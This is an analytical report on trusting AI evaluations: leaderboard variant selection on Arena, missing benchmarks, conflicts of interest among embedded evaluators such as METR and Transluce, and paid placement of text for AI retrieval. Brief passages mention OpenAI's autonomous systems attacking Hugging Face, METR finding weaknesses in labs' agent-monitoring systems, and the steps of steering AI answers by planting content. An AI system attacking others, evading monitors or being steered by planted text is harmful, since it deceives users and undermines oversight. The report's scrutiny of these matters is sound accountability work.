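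Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena leading up to the release, or 43 counting those on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had tested ten. The study covers about 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers found the private variants by collecting 5,800 comparisons themselves and using the anonymous models' answers about their identity.

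The researchers disclosed a conflict of interest. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed their model less often than proprietary ones.

LMArena first replied that its policy stopped developers from reporting their highest test score, since it published only the score of the model they released. Willison was disappointed because the reply didn't address the study's point that a developer can see all the private scores and then release the variant with the highest one.

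In a longer reply, Arena denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that the rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Arena promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, so some developers may not have known this. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs.

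### How much the best of several gains

Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant has a 7% chance of scoring at least 15 points above its true rating. With ten variants, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 50%. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will be too high on average by the following amounts.

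| Variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, a difference few users would notice, but it can move a model several places in the ranking. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different labels. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was statistical noise. A gap of this size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But a developer who publishes the better of two scores exploits that noise, knowingly or not.

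The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues gave two inconsistent figures from their simulations, about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 for 20. Arena pointed out that both figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores varied. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points in their scores, far more than the noise in a typical rating. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method behind the table gives about 14 for that case, so Arena's figure seems about right.

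Picking the highest-scoring variant can raise a developer's score further when the variants really differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. If the higher-scoring version really is better, releasing it helps users, as Arena argued, and the part of its lead that reflects better quality is not inflation. But a developer who can test only one version doesn't get this help in choosing which to release.

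New votes reduce the excess. If a model starts with 1,200 votes and a rating 20 points too high, another 2,000 votes after release bring the excess down to about 7.5 points (20 × 1,200/3,200). Dropping the earlier votes removes it. New votes don't correct the rating of a variant that has become good at pleasing Arena's voters but is no better at the work a customer needs.

The excess is also smaller if the variants' errors are correlated. This matters most for fixed benchmarks, where similar variants tend to fail on the same questions. On Arena, different visitors judge each variant on different requests, so the errors should be closer to independent. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that in their main scenarios, 27 correlated variants need the same statistical correction as five to 19 independent ones.

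The correlation is hard to estimate because it depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model and tested them on about 14,000 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 maths problems. The correlation was about 0.90 when all the questions were pooled. But the leaderboard they were studying gives each benchmark equal weight, so the smaller maths test contributed 91% of the random variation in the combined score, and the correlation of that score was 0.46. Picking the best variant gains √(1 − correlation) times as much as it would with independent errors, which is 32% as much at a correlation of 0.90 and 73% as much at 0.46.

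Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was not statistically significant, even assuming no private testing. The claim for the top-ranked model could still hold with about 13 to 17 hidden variants in their main scenarios, but not with 27. Buyers should therefore treat most neighbouring ranks as ties and ask about private variants mainly when a lead is otherwise convincing.

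### Who received the data, and which models disappeared

Developers that test models on Arena also receive visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while the 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A developer that hosts its own model sees every request the model gets, but if another company hosts it, the developer may have to ask for a 20% sample of the requests.

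Arena and the study largely agree on the total share of open models. Arena complained that the study put it at 8.8% when the correct figure was 40.9%, but the study's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones gives 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Its regression can correct the ratings for this, but the developers of those models still get more data.

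To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
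| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Taken at face value, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 rating points, ten times the gain from picking the best of 27 equal variants. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about real voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation might not hold for models trained on this kind of data. Large developers also have requests from their own users, so Arena's may help them less. The experiment is good evidence that such data helps on similar requests, but it doesn't measure how many points any company gained on the public leaderboard.

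Some new requests also repeat earlier ones. Of the requests that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

The study's evidence of unequal removal is weaker. Arena had stopped or almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. These 205 included 80% of the proprietary models, 88% of the open-weight ones and 89% of the fully open-source ones. Differences in age or quality might explain this modest gap. Removal can still distort ratings because the mix of requests changes over time. English fell from over 80% of requests in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian but was removed early would get too little credit for that skill.

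### What Arena has changed

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, explicitly allowed every developer to test several variants. In it, LMArena promised a public list of retired models from 15 June. It also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that outsiders could reproduce the rankings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 18 September the company began marking a model's score as preliminary if it had tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until the model receives enough new votes.

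The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score published at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Under Arena's 2026 rules, developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many private variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three. The rules include neither measure. Arena also promises only "a fraction" of the data, which is less than it promised in 2025 and may not be enough to reproduce the ranking.

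For a model with a preliminary score, the most useful figure would be a rating calculated only from votes cast after its release. Arena can produce one, since in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason in the changelog.

### Who pays the leaderboard companies

Arena sells evaluations to customers including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The Next Web reports that customers pay by use rather than by subscription, so Arena earns more when developers order more evaluations. If these include tests of private variants, a strict limit on variants would reduce Arena's revenue.

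In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double its valuation in January. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, with other investors including Salesforce Ventures and a16z. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI, so Arena's owners have stakes in competing developers. The smaller Design Arena has a similar business. According to Sacra, AI labs pay it for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and launch-day benchmarking, and a few large customers provide most of its revenue.

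These companies also have a good reason to be fair, since a ranking that nobody trusts is worth little to a developer. But their conflict of interest matters when they change a scoring rule. On 30 September 2026, Arena changed how it measures "steerability" in its ranking of AI agents. The old score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. The new score also gives credit for getting things right the first time. Arena wrote that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score did not reflect this advantage.

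Several of Arena's customers make such models, but the new rule is more sensible than the old one. Arena also announced the change and promised to publish recalculated scores. A checker could use those scores to see whether customers' models gained more than equally capable models from other developers, but only if Arena published a full list of its customers.

### Benchmarks missing from an announcement

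Developers can report selectively without a leaderboard's help. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how developers usually launch a model with results from specialised benchmarks, which lets them publish the good results and keep weaker ones private. A checker can look for this by comparing a model's launch announcement with earlier ones.

1. Collect the developer's announcements and technical reports for its last few models, including archived copies, since companies sometimes edit them.
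2. List every benchmark in them, with its version, the score and the model.
3. Merge different names for the same test, but keep different versions apart.
4. Mark the benchmarks that the developer reported for an earlier model but not for the new one, and look for a reason.
5. Find or run an independent test of the new model on those benchmarks.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar procedure to choose benchmarks to check for errors. For example, it treats "SWE-bench Verified" and "SWEBench-V" as one test and records which reports include it. It also merges the years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and discards benchmarks that appear in only one report. Someone looking for omissions should keep the years separate, because a developer could switch to the year on which its model did best. They should also keep benchmarks that appear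 in only one report, because a test that a developer reported once and never again is of particular interest.

Many omissions are innocent. Suppose a developer reported ten benchmarks for its last model but only seven of them for the new one. The old model scored 97% and 98% on two of the missing three, so those tests left little room for improvement. It scored 61% on the third. Suppose an independent tester then runs both models on that third benchmark with the same settings. If the new model does worse than the old one, despite improving on all seven reported tests, the announcement gave too favourable a picture. If the new model scores 75%, the developer may have omitted the benchmark just to shorten the table.

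*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests for selective reporting across the whole industry. It compares nine benchmarks that at least one leading lab had reported with ten that none had. If labs trained for the reported benchmarks or published only flattering scores, their models should look more capable on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant. The result is mildly reassuring, but the test uses few benchmarks and counts a benchmark as reported even if only one lab reported it. It could easily miss a company that dropped a single bad result.

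The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much developers disclose. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 over two editions, according to figures cited in *Frontier Lag* (2026). The index also covers matters such as labour practices, so the fall doesn't show that developers are hiding more test results.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological risks with a reporting checklist, and finds that they vary considerably in detail. Developers may prefer low scores on these evaluations, and may also have good security reasons for withholding example questions. The paper recommends giving the full details to an independent third party in such cases. It also suggests that developers publicly state in advance what results would indicate a substantial increase in risk, which would make it easier to notice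 if one of those results was never reported.

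## Judging whether an outside evaluator is independent

When a developer has good reason to keep the details of a safety test private, it can show them to an independent outsider. The public then has to trust the outsider, because nobody can repeat the assessment without the developer's permission. Readers can still check the evaluator's ties to the developer and its freedom to publish. These checks became more urgent in September 2026, when several developers backed the idea of embedded evaluators.

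### Which ties to look for

The most obvious tie is payment, which can be in kind as well as in money. The nonprofit METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI, writes that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens. Developers bill for the use of a model by the token, a fragment of text, so METR is getting some of that use for free. Tokens for testing the company's own model give an evaluator little beyond the test itself. But METR also uses its tokens for research and engineering, which is closer to income because it would otherwise have to buy them.

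An evaluator who owns shares in a developer gains if a reassuring report raises the share price. An evaluator whose husband or sister owns the shares has a similar interest. Shares in a competitor create the opposite incentive, to be too harsh.

People also move between developers and evaluators. A former employee may still have friends at the company or own shares in it, but may also know especially well where to look for problems. An evaluator who hopes to work there soon has a more obvious reason to be lenient.

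A nonprofit can refuse all payment from developers and still rely on donors who got rich from developers' shares. Those donors can bias the field without asking evaluators for anything, by funding the ones who already agree with them. This is industrial selection, which the drug companies in Holman and Bruner's simulation also used.

Unless a law gives evaluators a right of access, they need the developer's permission to evaluate its systems again. An evaluator might therefore soften a report even if the company has never paid it, and a list of payments or shareholdings would not reveal this incentive.

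Finally, a developer may control publication. Even if the evaluator is impartial, the developer can then bias what the public sees by removing evidence from the report or delaying its release until interest has faded.

### AEF-1, clause by clause

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Evaluators can fill in its checklist and publish the answers with their results. METR, SecureBio and the research lab Transluce were among the first to use it, according to the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

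The table covers the main conflict-of-interest clauses. Most of the wording comes from Joe Bak-Coleman's critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He also led the study of industry ties in social media research. "System provider" means the developer.

| Clause | Requirement | What a reader should also ask |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The system provider did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Does a competitor control it? Does anyone have strong influence short of control? |
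| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes and follows a conflict-of-interest policy | How strict is the policy? |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Did the evaluator recognise every such tie as a conflict? |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including any that a competitor holds in it | Who else with a stake in the result has money in the evaluator? |
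| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the system provider or a direct competitor | Did they work there recently, or are they hoping to? |

Clause 2.2 rules out control by the developer. Clause 2.4 requires disclosure, so an evaluator with serious conflicts can satisfy it by reporting them. The reader has to decide whether the report is trustworthy.

Clause 2.4 is also broader than the specific questions under it. A pending job offer from the developer is surely a potential conflict, so an evaluator who hid one would arguably break the clause, even after truthfully answering "no" to the question about current employment. But people tend to answer only the questions a form asks, so a question about job offers would uncover more of these offers.

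### Transluce's policy and METR's test

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, discloses its funding from employees of AI developers. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and Transluce received nothing from the developers themselves. It had not carried out any paid evaluations. The policy allows them, but Transluce must disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same.

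Donors who make unrestricted gifts have no formal say in how the recipient spends them, but Transluce would have lost almost a third of its 2025 income if Anthropic's employees had stopped giving. This is a reason to check Transluce's evaluations of Anthropic for leniency. Its evaluations of OpenAI should be checked for excessive harshness as well as leniency, because its larger tie is to Anthropic, a competitor.

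The 38% may also understate these ties. Transluce counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they donated. A donor who had left OpenAI a month earlier with a large block of shares would not count.

Transluce bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. This includes interests held through a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant. Transluce does not automatically bar former employees or people with job offers from the developer. But staff must report potential conflicts, and Transluce can then take them off the evaluation or have others scrutinise their work.

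METR uses a more general test, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then imagine publishing it all and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust" in the result.

This test can cover a sister's shares, a job interview or a close friendship without listing them. It also takes account of what the person did, because someone who formatted the charts is much less of a concern than someone who wrote the conclusions. However, METR has to guess how an outsider would react, and people in a small field where such ties are common may find them less troubling than the public would. METR could check its guesses by showing some past cases to people outside the field.

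### What the companies promised in September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in a September essay to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. He compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. On 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman's promise came after the field learned details of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

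Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the accord includes a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised, since a company could keep it without giving an evaluator anything like an employee's access.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, now with more than 100 signatories, that set five minimum conditions.

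1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings.
2. Each developer should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
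4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Evaluators would gain work and influence if every developer had to admit them. But the conditions would also bind the evaluators, and are stricter than the terms some of them have since accepted.

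### What the companies agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture is a good test of these criteria. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's money. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and they will adopt it more readily if they think the models are safe. Someone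 judging Accenture's independence would want to know how much of Anthropic's investment will go to Accenture and what other business the two companies do together.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He thought the agreements plausibly met the Accord but fell short of the promise.

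Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some terms of two of the OpenAI agreements. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes Anthropic's terms with METR.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
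|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six researchers | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models and selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
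| Employee statements | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish them only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo establishes the facts independently | Not among the announced terms |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it only in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
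| Right to comment | METR can say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Transluce can say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's rule on employee statements could protect readers from errors, since an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong and a formal confirmation makes the company responsible for the statement's accuracy. But if an employee tells Apollo about a real problem and Apollo finds no other evidence of it, OpenAI can keep the problem out of the report by refusing to confirm the statement. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had refused.

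Other evidence may be hard to find. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

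Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that goes beyond the redactions the open letter would allow. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal model and no sign of it in the released ones, it couldn't mention the problem in its public report. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone besides OpenAI's managers will see them.

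Transluce staff also need OpenAI's approval to take part. OpenAI needs to screen people who will handle secrets, but it could use the same power to keep out its critics. Readers should therefore ask whether it rejected anyone. Transluce isn't accepting payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions.

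The other two agreements differ in who will use the results. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The public can't rely on work of this kind as an independent check, though it may well make models safer.

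### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In his November post, Bak-Coleman argues that the evaluators, the developers and the charities that fund AI safety are too closely connected for the public to regard the evaluators as independent. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a similar network of charities paid for the evaluators.

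People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. His December post examines the standard and finds five gaps.

**Past work and job offers.** AEF-1's employment question covers only people who currently work for the developer or a competitor. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

- A person working on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist correctly recorded "no" for simultaneous employment.
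- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's summary confirms that OpenAI was one of the four companies it assessed. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the researcher's recent job.
- A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to OpenAI's own report on that model. Under Transluce's current policy, past consulting doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, though staff must report potential conflicts.

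Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure section, so METR had told readers about the conflict even though the standard's question missed it. This supports his criticism of the question, but is also evidence that METR's practice is better than the checklist. At least one developer has recognised the problem. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has rules on conflict disclosure and "cool off periods", usually a wait before someone can move between evaluator and developer.

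Clause 2.2 mentions control by the developer under test, but not by its competitors. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which will assess OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. OpenAI's announcement confirms Goodfire's role. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the investment doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. In medicine, two American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

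**Relatives.** Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister before assessing it, and argues that no specific question in the checklist would catch this. The general duty in clause 2.4 would probably cover it, but only if the evaluator admitted it was a conflict.

**Future access.** His invented evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him back after a critical report. Disclosure can't do much about this, because every evaluator without legal powers has the same worry. Secure funding, which the open letter asks for, would help an evaluator survive losing access but wouldn't restore that access.

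Bak-Coleman argues that donors to evaluators can have stakes in AI companies that AEF-1 doesn't require anyone to disclose. Transluce reports how much of its funding comes from people who work at AI developers, but that figure excludes donations from investors who have a large stake in a developer and don't work at one. Asking every small donor for a list of investments would be excessive, but an evaluator could reasonably ask anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of its income.

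He expects some people to reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. Selling shares ends the financial interest, but transferring them to a charity may not, because the amount a foundation can give away depends on the price of any developer shares it still holds.

Bak-Coleman's broader argument is about public trust, and the network he describes is a good reason to ask for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that any evaluation was wrong. A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who know how to test these systems, because they have worked at a developer or for a group with the same donors. Narrower rules against job negotiations during an evaluation, or against large donors with undisclosed stakes, would exclude far fewer of them.

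*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is harsher. It quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The last point is a good objection to Amodei's comparison with banking, since bank supervisors don't need the bank's permission to stay. But METR can still find errors and publish them.

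### What METR's critical reports show

METR has often criticised the companies that give it access. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and had overly coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no".

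METR has also found weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. According to METR's list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, which METR reported in March. In October, METR reported weaknesses in OpenAI's system after a three-week test by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

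METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) was milder. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis could have improved the report in places.

An evaluator that wanted only to please developers would probably publish less criticism than this. To see how much this should change a reader's mind, suppose the reader initially thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be captured or independent. Suppose also that an independent evaluator would criticise a given risk report 80% of the time, and that a captured one would do so 40% of the time to look credible. One critical report then lowers the chance of capture from 50% to 33% (0.4/(0.4 + 0.8)). Four would lower it to about 6% if each were separate evidence, but METR's reports share staff and funders, so they lower it by less.

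The result also depends on which criticisms a captured evaluator could still make. If it could attack a company's methods as freely as an independent evaluator would, so long as it accepted the main conclusion, readers couldn't use criticism of methods to tell the two apart. In May, METR disputed Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was very low. An independent evaluator would write the same thing if the risk really was low, but this doesn't show what METR would do if it thought the risk was high.

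METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to a disagreement over substance. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This finding was inconvenient because such thresholds are meant to mark when a company should take more care.

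Critical reports also can't show whether a company was selective about what it let the evaluator study. The tobacco industry's research council funded much sound work while steering most of its money away from research on smoking. OpenAI could similarly get an honest and critical report on one training run while keeping METR away from a worse one. There is no sign that it has done so, but checking would require a list of the runs and an explanation of how OpenAI chose among them.

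METR has kept its access so far despite its criticism, which is some evidence about future access. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months after the May review, and OpenAI announced a new agreement less than four weeks after METR published the weaknesses in its monitoring. But both companies had publicly promised to admit evaluators, and dropping METR would have been embarrassing. They may be less patient with criticism when fewer people are watching.

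### Checking one evaluation line by line

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is a useful case because it involves several of these ties. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to AP's summary (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a narrower finding, that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

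| Check | Evidence | Next question |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Companies including Anthropic have given METR access and tokens | How much are the tokens worth, and how much of METR's other work depends on them? |
| Shares | Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its equity | Do METR's staff or their close relatives have any? |
| Staff movement | One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic | What did this person write or decide? |
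| Donors' holdings | METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 | Which large donors own shares in Anthropic or its competitors? |
| Future access | METR needs Anthropic's permission to continue | Has Anthropic narrowed METR's access after an unwelcome finding? |
| Publication | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Has anyone else without a stake seen the redacted evidence? |

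The job talks are a real conflict of interest. METR's staff wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a slight wish to please matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. Still, one person's vote was unlikely to decide the result. If six of ten assessors had favoured "about twice as fast", removing one of the six would still leave a majority of five out of nine. The person's role also matters, because someone who drafted the report or led the discussion could have influenced the others.

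It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A high figure could impress investors before its planned share sale, and it would support Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down. But it could also bring stricter regulation and suggest that the company had crossed its own warning threshold. A reader therefore can't tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down to allow for bias.

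Publication is the biggest problem. When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access in October, it described redaction rights limited to narrow categories. But METR reports that for this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Readers should go by the terms stated in the evaluation itself. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a plausible reason, and even the open letter would allow redactions to protect critical intellectual property. But readers are left with METR's conclusion and little of the evidence for it.

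METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It was also able to publish some material unflattering to Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that figure but gave readers the wrong impression. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison but didn't, which is some evidence that it wasn't using redaction just to avoid embarrassment.

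The estimate of about two is therefore worth taking seriously, but it relies heavily on METR's judgement. The best further check would be for a second evaluator, with different donors and nobody in job talks with Anthropic, to read the unredacted evidence and make its own estimate before seeing METR's.

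## Tracing who places text where AI systems will read it

A brand can change what an AI system tells customers by putting text online where the system will find it, without influencing the model's developer or testers. Such text can affect answers within hours through retrieval, but it affects what a model has learned only after a later training run. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 concerns retrieval.

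### How the trade works

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing and placing pages so that AI answers mention or cite them. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which tries to raise a page's rank in search results. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 GEO providers. According to its table of services, all 13 advertised content writing, ten advertised monitoring AI answers, and six advertised posting across several sites. Entry prices ran from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market and started at $280 a year in China.

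The Beijing newspaper investigation *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (北京青年报, 2026) describes how providers typically get a client's brand into AI answers. The provider and client choose which AI systems and questions to target. The provider then writes articles about the brand and places them on news sites that charge for publication, or on blog accounts at large web portals. Finally, it asks the AI systems about the product again. If the brand was missing before and now appears with the intended description, the provider considers the basic job done. Clients also want the description to be favourable and the brand to appear however people word the question. Many clients are small brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns, or sellers of health products and cosmetics.

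This is a poor way to measure success, because AI answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a system already names a brand in 10% of its answers. A provider that asks once before the campaign has a 90% chance of not seeing the brand. If it asks 20 times afterwards, it has an 88% chance of seeing the brand at least once. A provider that did nothing could therefore appear to have succeeded about 79% of the time. In a fair test, the provider would ask the same questions equally often before and after the campaign, and compare the change with that of similar brands that hadn't paid.

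### Reddit and the nonexistent wristband

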